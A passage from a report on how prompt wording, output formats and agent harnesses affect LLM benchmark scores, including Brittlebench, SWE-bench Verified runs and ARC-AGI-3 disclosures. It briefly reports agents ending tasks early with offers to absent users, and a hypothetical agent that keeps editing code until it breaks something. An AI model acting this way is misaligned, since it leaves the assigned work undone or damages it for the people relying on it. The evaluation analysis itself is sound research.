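Bad scoring doesn't explain the losses. When a reply broke the format, Lee and colleagues searched for the answer by other means, and in mathematics they used an LLM judge because their rules kept missing correct answers inside the markup. Enforcing the formats raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy with free-form answers was 61.5%.

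The more likely cause is that a format request shortens the model's working. Structured replies were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when the length changed most. Accuracy mostly recovered when the models answered freely first and then formatted the answer in a second step. Letting them think before replying usually helped as well, although it made 11 of 72 comparisons significantly worse. This suggests that models that think by default will lose little or no accuracy to format requests on questions with fixed answers. The same remedy failed for writing tasks, where LaTeX still lowered the quality of the text.

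A request for JSON also makes the prompt longer, because it has to describe the fields. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) addresses this by adding a prompt that asks for the same analysis in ordinary prose. That prompt is 1,280 characters long, compared with 1,774 for the JSON version. Lee and colleagues had a free-answer prompt but no additional prompt of this kind, so some of the loss they measured may come from the extra text.

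Enforcing a format can greatly lower a particular model's accuracy. When software forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a number. Enforced JSON did not lower its accuracy on the same problems, probably because OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON. On the logic puzzles, requesting a format without enforcing it raised the model's score by 7 to 14 points. The requested template had a field for reasoning, which seems to have made the model work through the clues more carefully. Evaluators can't use that template with every current model, because a reasoning field can trigger a refusal in some versions of Claude.

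### The providers' likely defence

A provider could answer most of these results by pointing out that its guide is for people building products. Developers want a support assistant to keep the right tone, return data that their software can read and finish the job without stopping to ask questions. A test that counts correct option letters measures none of this. Meincke's remark about roles supports this defence, as does the *PromptPack* developers' decision to keep XML for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

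The defence covers roles and most of the advice on layout, but some recommendations concern correctness, such as Anthropic's to include good examples and to place long documents above the question. The independent evidence on examples is mixed. Searching for good examples added almost nothing to chain-of-thought prompting on HELM, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute found that some models respond to them particularly well.

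If advice on roles and tone was never meant to raise accuracy, an evaluator who ignores it in a knowledge test is still testing the model fairly.

### Which advice has support

The best-supported advice is to state the answer format clearly and to request step-by-step reasoning only from models that don't already reason. Stating the format makes answers more consistent and easier to mark, and requesting reasoning raises average accuracy. An evaluator can do both without following one provider's guide, for example by putting the same format request in every model's prompt.

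Expert roles don't consistently raise accuracy, and neither do politeness, threats or offers of a tip. The evidence gives no general reason to prefer one kind of markup, but it justifies trying a second layout when a prompt is hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Structured replies are probably safe for models that reason before answering, provided the evaluator compares a sample with free-form answers to catch a failure like GPT-5.4 nano's.

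None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Their results may apply to these models, since newer models have generally been less sensitive to layout than older ones, but Eliav's results for Sonnet 5 show that layout can still affect a recent model when the prompt is very long. The studies also did not test the advice most specific to 2026, which is to delete old instructions such as requests to double-check and detailed plans. Almost all the evidence that this helps still comes from the providers.

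## How much wording still moves scores and rankings

Most of the studies that found large prompt effects used small open models or models from 2023 and 2024, so newer and larger models might no longer have the problem. Romanou and colleagues tested this with *Brittlebench*, software that makes small changes to the questions in existing benchmarks and measures how far accuracy falls.

They tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple choice (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA). The other two, HumanEval and GSM8K, require written answers, and they ran these on two of the open models. They made 15 changes of four kinds:

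- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or leave out short words such as "the".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

An LLM judge checked 2,400 questions with the word-level changes most likely to alter the meaning and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them. The table shows how much the most harmful change of each kind lowers scores, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, so a typical change lowers scores less.

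| Model | Unchanged questions | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
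| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, is the 21.61 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Some of that loss probably comes from scoring, because the harness accepted only an option written between special answer tags. When the prompt also contained few-shot examples, the quotation marks lowered the model's accuracy from 33% to 11%, far below what guessing would give. Wrong choices alone would not lower accuracy that far, so many replies probably contained no answer the harness could read.

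Random runs of up to ten spaces lowered Claude's score the most. Typos lowered it by 4.28 points, but the default settings gave each word a 50% chance of getting one, which is far more typos than most people make.

GPT-5 lost 9.32 points from typos and up to 5.66 from paraphrases. The paraphrase losses varied greatly between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it scored below the small open model Qwen3 8B even on unchanged questions, so these results are weak evidence about GPT-5 at its normal settings.

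Typos and stray spaces matter to a company whose customers type in a hurry, but nobody needs a provider's guide to avoid them. The paraphrase column is more relevant to someone deciding how to word a prompt, and it shows that seven of the eight models lost 1.2 points or less. However, the paraphrasing was of the questions, while the guides mostly advise on the instructions around them.

The two benchmarks with written answers gave more erratic results. Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval fell from 37% to under 1% with word-level changes, because the model copied the errors into its code, where a split name such as "numbe r" stops the program from running. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54% on the unchanged questions and 66% with augmentation. Thakur and colleagues tested the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K questions with a different harness, and it scored 83%. The harness apparently affected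 the Llama results more than any change to the questions did.

### What a 63% chance of a new ranking means

A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models, and even one swap between adjacent models counts as a new ranking.

Romanou and colleagues changed the wording and formatting of prompts and compared the resulting model rankings with the original order. The rank correlation, averaged over the benchmarks, was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, 0.84 to 0.89 with paraphrases, 0.82 with typos and 0.63 with added line breaks. Typos lowered the open models' scores many times more than paraphrases did, but changed the ranking only slightly more. This suggests that many of the models that swapped places had nearly equal scores, so a few changed answers could reorder them.

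### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over all questions and all versions of them,

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. V_prompt is large when it gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. If a model answers a question correctly in a fraction p of the versions, the variance within that question is p(1 − p), and V_prompt is the average of these values across questions.

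| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

In this invented example, nine of the 16 answers are right, so Var(Y) = 9/16 × 7/16 ≈ 0.246. V_prompt is the average of the last column, about 0.109. V_item, the variance of the four shares, is about 0.137. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by Var(Y), or 44%.

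In the real data, this score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. When Romanou and colleagues pooled the models, it was above half for MMLU and GPQA. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have learned about the same amount of the material and differ mainly in how well they handle surface changes. Guessing is another possible explanation for GPQA, because the smaller models can't solve many of its questions and any alteration may change a guess.

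A benchmark score can be stable even when the brittleness score is high. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the last one in half of them. Its accuracy stays between 99% and 100%, but its brittleness score is 50%, because nearly all of its answers are right and there is little other variation. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a study of 132,000 prompt variants, found that prompts with high scores also vary less. When answers are marked right or wrong, some of this pattern is arithmetic, because the variance, p(1 − p), shrinks as the share of correct answers, p, approaches 1.

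V_prompt also includes random variation, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. If question C is a coin toss for the model, four runs of one identical prompt could produce two right answers and two wrong ones, and all of that variance would count as prompt variance in the formula. They therefore call their estimate an upper bound. They also note that harsher changes would raise every model's brittleness score, so scores from studies that used different changes aren't comparable.

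### Synonyms, sentence structure and opinions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed vocabulary and grammar separately to find out which parts of a question's wording matter most. For each question, they made one version in which a language model replaced words with synonyms, and another that kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on MMLU, on 1,000 reading questions from SQuAD, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with written answers.

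| Benchmark | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from new sentence structure | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau), synonyms | Rank correlation, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The loss of 7.72 points on MMLU probably overstates the effect of ordinary synonyms. One example in the paper is a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The reworded version changes that answer to "Ladder of necessities". The rewriting model was instructed to preserve technical terms, but here it replaced the name of the theory, which is what the question tests. A student who had learned the name could also be misled.

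Kostić and colleagues found that rewording the questions lowered larger models' scores more than smaller models' on MMLU, but less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU pattern is partly a floor effect. The smallest models did no better than guessing on the original questions, so their scores had little room to fall.

Thakur and colleagues report much larger numbers for eight open-weight models on GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. They tested about 20 versions of each problem. A model's worst-case score counts only the problems it got right in every version, and its best-case score counts those it got right in at least one. The two scores differed by 74.7 points on average. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of best-case scores. Rewording only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points, because that option then had more chances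 to be chosen than the wrong ones.

The results for individual kinds of rewording are more informative. Adding white space turned 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% wrong. Rewording also corrected some wrong answers. Writing problems in symbols turned 25.3% of correct answers wrong and corrected 20.1% of wrong ones. For a model with 60% accuracy, that would be a net loss of about 7 percentage points.

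Some of the rewordings may have changed the problem. One example asks for the total thickness of four books, and one version splits it into smaller questions. The printed excerpt of that version doesn't give the thicknesses. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was right if the full version leaves them out too. A language model approved each version, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare its decisions with human judgement.

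They also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording. Strong models did lose more from rewording than they gained, but a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. The two strongest models had the narrowest ranges between best and worst case on both GSM8K and MMLU. On GSM8K, their ranges were 61 points each, compared with 71 to 88 for the others.

Questions about opinions have no correct answer, so researchers measure whether a model gives the same answer when the prompt changes. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three factual benchmarks with three surveys of political views and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Its consistency score is the share of prompt versions that produce a model's most common answer to a question. The score averaged 0.849 for factual questions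 and 0.787 for surveys.

Rewording had little effect on factual or survey questions. Consistency under paraphrase was 0.938 and 0.888 respectively, and with synonyms it was 0.938 and 0.933. Changing the order of the options lowered it to 0.485 and 0.328. These last figures are surprisingly low. In Parupudi's study of 26 configurations, models got 60% of factual questions right in all six option orders, which alone would put average consistency above 0.6. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels, such as numbers, back to the original letters, but they don't mention doing the same for reordered options. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same option after that option moved from A to C would count as inconsistent.

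### Rewording an instruction

Wording has a larger effect on recent models when it expresses the instruction that a benchmark tests. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off), to answer 100 simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words, so scoring didn't require extracting an answer or using a judge. The table gives the share of replies with the right length for the eleven models in the main analysis.

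| Instruction | Right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

The plain instruction scored 49.2% when Zhan and colleagues ran it again, so random variation can't explain these differences. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain them either, because the double negative at the top did as well as the plain instruction. In a separate comparison of nine models, the plain instruction scored 54.9%, while the ordinary sentence "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%.

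The wording also changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N". Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with that wording. Of the pairs of models whose scores differed under both wordings, 24.1% changed order.

These results support the guides' advice to give clear, direct instructions. They are weak evidence about scores on physics or law questions, where the instruction is usually just to give the letter of the correct answer. But an instruction-following benchmark that uses a single template for each rule partly measures how well each model handles those templates.

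### Why equivalent prompts get different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause inside the model. A language model converts a prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and changes this state layer by layer before predicting the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that they give the correct next token. If the states are close together, a standard approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) gives

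|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in the hidden state, and the last term is the distance between the two states. The predictions must be nearly equal if either factor is close to zero. A large product allows them to differ but doesn't guarantee it.

Liu and Chu compare language models with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together in most of its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70. The gradient fell in later layers, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit on the difference rose. Typos usually moved the hidden state further than paraphrases did, probably because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens. Romanou and colleagues also found larger losses from typos.

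To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, so one prompt made the token about 12 times as likely as the other. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or a factor of about two.

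The experiment shows that the differences pass through the hidden state, but a reduction was unsurprising because the model finished its computation from the other prompt's state. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, while their formula for language models uses unscaled vectors, which tend to get longer in later layers. Some of the increase to 70 may reflect this added length rather than prompts moving apart in meaning. All eleven models in the study were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and none was trained to reason at length. A model that writes out its reasoning could reach the same answer from two different starting points.

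### Models that reason before answering

The evidence that reasoning protects against changes in wording is encouraging but limited. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting on questions with typos, missing short words or extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% (2.79 points) without chain-of-thought and from 93.02% to 90.64% (2.38 points) with it. Reasoning raised accuracy but removed only about 15% of the loss. Both losses are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost to the same changes in the main results, perhaps partly because this comparison left out questions whose answers the harness couldn't extract.

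Models trained to reason were much steadier in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026). The study tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, using three very different prompts. One simply asked for the answer, another assigned an expert role and prescribed a method of step-by-step analysis, and the third required a single letter as the response.

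| Model | Simple question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also established that any differences were smaller than 2 points. The best models had little room to vary because they scored close to 100%, but the lowest-scoring model, with 8 billion parameters, also stayed within 1.5 points. On a separate test of only 77 questions, that model's scores had ranged from 53% to 70%, which suggested a large prompt effect that the bigger sample didn't confirm.

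Ku changed only the instructions, whereas *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, reworded the problems themselves. Accuracy was similar for both versions, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved both versions of a problem less often than they solved each version. Part of that gap would appear without any rewording, because a model is less likely to answer correctly twice than once. Stronger and newer models were more consistent.

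*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared recent models with thinking on and off. In both modes, each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs, but ten pairs are too few to show whether thinking helps.

There is very little evidence on models released in the second half of 2026, and none of it measures accuracy. *AlienBench* (2026) used six wordings of a request to describe an alien creature, tested them on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and scored how unusual the creature was. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested 262 reworded decision prompts on four models at their lowest thinking settings and found no reliable shift in what the models would attend to first. Neither shows how much a paraphrase would change the GPQA Diamond score of GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

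### Compared with the gaps between leading models

Leading models often score within a point or two of each other on question benchmarks, so even a small prompt effect can change their ranking, but only if it affects some models more than others.

In Kostić and colleagues' study, the top three models on MMLU were GPT-OSS-120b (86.1%), Qwen3-235B (85.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (84.9%). Replacing words with synonyms lowered their scores by 9.7, 9.4 and 8.8 points respectively, many times the gaps between them. GPT-OSS-120b still led with 76.4% because the losses were so similar, and the other two tied at 76.1%. GPT-OSS-120b's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash shrank from 1.2 points to 0.3.

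Changes to the questions affected Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 less similarly in Romanou and colleagues' tests. Claude led by 4.7 points on the unchanged questions and stayed ahead with each of the 15 changes, but its lead ranged from 2.7 points with extra spaces to 10.0 with one type of paraphrase.

When two models have similar scores, their order can change even without a significant prompt effect. In Ku's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4 with two of the prompts and 0.2 points lower, or about two questions, with the third. With 1,037 questions and accuracy near 98%, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the models' order was uncertain even before Ku changed the prompt.

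## When the test is an agent

A multiple-choice question needs one prompt and one reply. An agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task, and at each step the model receives a prompt that contains the original instructions, its earlier replies and the output of its tools. The evaluator writes only the start of this text. If a word in the instructions changes the model's first move, every later prompt changes too.

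An agent's harness includes the scaffold, which holds the system prompt, tool descriptions, a method for shortening the conversation when it grows too long, and rules for when to stop. The evaluator also sets the reasoning effort. These parts affect one another. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 guide that the effort setting controls both how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. A higher setting can therefore fill the conversation with tool output and make the harness shorten the conversation sooner.

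Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the fixed text that three harnesses for coding agents send with every step. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool for running commands. The other two add tools for searching and editing files, and they shorten long conversations automatically. An evaluator who swaps one harness for another can therefore change the tools and the handling of long conversations as well as the wording of the prompt.

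### One bug fix, step by step

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the model receives the code as it stood before the fix and the written bug report. In an invented example, the report complains that a date function crashes on an empty string. A run in a simple harness could go like this:

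1. The harness starts a container, an isolated environment with the project's code in it, and sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the bug report.
2. The model replies with a command that searches for the function. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back.
3. Several steps later, the model has found the faulty line. It explains the cause and asks whether it should add a check for empty strings. This reply contains no command.
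4. The harness treats a reply without a command as the end of the task.
5. The harness runs the tests that the bug caused to fail, and others that passed before and should still pass. The code hasn't changed, so the first set fails and the model gets no credit.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends an instruction for this problem: "Only terminate your turn when you are sure that the problem is solved." With that line in the system prompt, the model might edit the file at step 3, run the tests and pass, even though it diagnosed the bug equally well in both runs.

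A change to the harness could have the same effect. Deep into a long session, Claude Fable 5 occasionally writes that it will run a command but doesn't run it, and Anthropic notes that replying "continue" is enough to restart it. If a harness sent that reply automatically, the instruction to persist might add nothing. The instruction could also do harm, for example if an agent that had already fixed the bug kept changing the code until it broke something else.

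METR saw a mild form of this habit when it ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that many runs ended with an offer to a user who didn't exist, such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR expects that prompting the model not to give up early could help moderately, but it didn't test this.

### Two opposite claims from OpenAI

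OpenAI has reported large gains from adding instructions to an agent's prompt and, a year later, from removing them.

| | GPT-4.1 guide (2025) | GPT-5.6 guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Added three instructions: persist, use tools instead of guessing, plan before each tool call | Removed repeated instructions and examples, and simplified tool descriptions |
| Reported gain | "close to 20%" | Roughly 10–15% |
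| Tokens and cost | Not given | 41–66% fewer tokens, 33–67% lower cost |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified, run internally | "a sample of internal coding-agent eval runs" |
| Prompts printed | The three instructions and the best-scoring prompt, but not the original prompt | None of those compared |
| Number of runs and variation between them | Not given | Not given |

Neither guide makes clear whether its percentages are percentage points or relative changes. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified as 54.6%. If the model reached about 55% with the three instructions, it scored about 35% without them if the gain was in percentage points, or about 46% if the gain was relative.

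The GPT-4.1 gain is probably real, whether it is read as 9 points or 20, because both are larger than the usual variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. But OpenAI also credits planning alone with 4% and a different way of passing tool descriptions with 2%, and rerunning the same prompt could produce differences of that size. The GPT-5.6 figures are harder to judge, because a 10% proportional gain on a score of 50% is only 5 points.

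Even a real gain wouldn't show that the wording caused it. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers, so an instruction to plan before each tool call adds reasoning as well as changing the wording. The GPT-5.6 comparison changed instructions, examples and tool descriptions together. A shorter prompt also leaves more of any token limit for the task itself, which could raise the score whatever text was deleted. OpenAI advises developers to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same tests, and results reported that way would have been much more informative.

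The two claims are compatible. Adding one line that tells an agent to continue can help when it stops too early, and removing repeats can help when the prompt already contains that instruction four times. OpenAI's best-scoring prompt for GPT-4.1 contains it in at least four forms, including "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem", and is the kind of prompt that the GPT-5.6 guide recommends trimming.

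Repeating the GPT-4.1 experiment on a current model wouldn't settle much. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every model OpenAI examined had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and a model that remembers the fix has less need of a good prompt.

### A wording change among other changes

A better-isolated result comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in the product and none in the models. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its choices. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to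 ≤25 words" and to limit most final replies to 100 words.

Users experienced all three as a general decline, and Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The company had tested the length limit for weeks without seeing a loss. It then removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is much closer to a test of wording than either of OpenAI's reports. But Anthropic doesn't name the test or give its size, and a drop in one test out of many could be chance, though the same result in two models makes that less likely.

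Besides changing the model's style, the length limit may have reduced its reasoning, because an agent can use the text between tool calls to work out what to do next.

### What providers disclose

Providers now attach notes to many agent scores, and the notes can matter more than the ranking. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model must discover. The launch table also listed GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra ran in the company's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance".

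ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives results for both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's version, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, as Willison explains, compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds a run with reasoning effort set to none.

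| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Not given | 7.8% | Not given |

In the standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement, but an evaluator who attributed all 92 points to the new model would be wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that the same two settings tripled Sol's results. The settings control what the model remembers, so these gains do not come from the wording of requests.

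OpenAI was more open about the prompt for FrontierCode, which tests whether a model's code meets the standards of a real project. It printed Astra's extra instructions in a footnote, including advice to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. They end with "The goal is clean, mergeable code", which nearly describes what the benchmark rewards. OpenAI says the text resembles part of Codex's own instructions and that it didn't optimise the prompt for the test. Only Astra's scores carry the footnote, so the rival models may not have had the same help. Astra still finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5 on the extended version, with 64.5% against 64.9%. Because the instructions are public, anyone with access to the benchmark could run Astra without them and measure the difference.

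The same page states that each score is "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the effort level after seeing the results favours lucky runs, just as choosing the best of several prompts does.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic ran Fable 5 at maximum effort and averaged its scores over five trials unless it notes otherwise, and took competitors' scores from their own reports. Maximum effort isn't always best, though. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level it had listed as best for Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from maximum to high.

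Some scores combine the work of more than one model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for GPT-5.5 "with Codex CLI". Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Digital Applied reports that safety filters interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and the older Opus 4.8 finished them. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed equally on the other attempts, the switch to Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate on the interrupted ones by about 18 percentage points. The 84.3% is therefore a fair estimate of what a customer would get on these tasks, but it understates what Fable 5 can do.

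Two providers can also publish different scores for the same model. Vellum reports Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench Science, where Fable 5 scored 24.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. OpenAI's table has the same score for Sol but 21.4% for Fable 5, which puts Sol ahead. Each score in Anthropic's table has a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

### Harness swaps compared with reruns

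Outside evaluators have found that the choice of harness can greatly affect scores, especially with older models. In tests by Brand and Denain, DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while its developer reported 57.6% with another harness. Some models in their tests often couldn't call their tools. Later, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on the same benchmark by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, with scores of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

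METR found no such advantage for the providers' products. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat a very simple harness for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's own harness for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tasks require the agent to work alone.

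Liu and Han help to reconcile these findings by comparing each harness swap with an unchanged rerun. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, on which Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

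This is indirect evidence that the system prompt's wording now has little effect on SWE-bench Verified scores, since one harness sends about 20 times as much fixed text as the other. It isn't conclusive, because the harnesses also differ in their tools and context handling, and a helpful prompt could be making up for a worse tool. Models that have seen the solutions may also be less affected by the choice of harness.

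There were clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. In 34 attempts, the model's response reached a length limit and OpenCode didn't ask it to continue; 33 of those attempts failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have recommended the wrong harness for the other.

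Liu and Han also suggest why some published gaps are so large. Most come from single runs, and the harnesses aren't always equally well connected to the benchmark. In one study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference reflects the incomplete connection more than the design of the harness.

In other recent comparisons, the model also usually mattered more than the harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which asks agents to organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores still differed by 5.3 points between harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects across its benchmarks was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But the harness range was 0.087,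 or nearly 9 points if scores run from 0 to 1, and leading models often differ by less.

### Pokémon with fewer aids

In some cases, models have needed less help from the harness as they have improved. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even when their harness supplied helpful tools. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished the game with a minimal harness and only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state.

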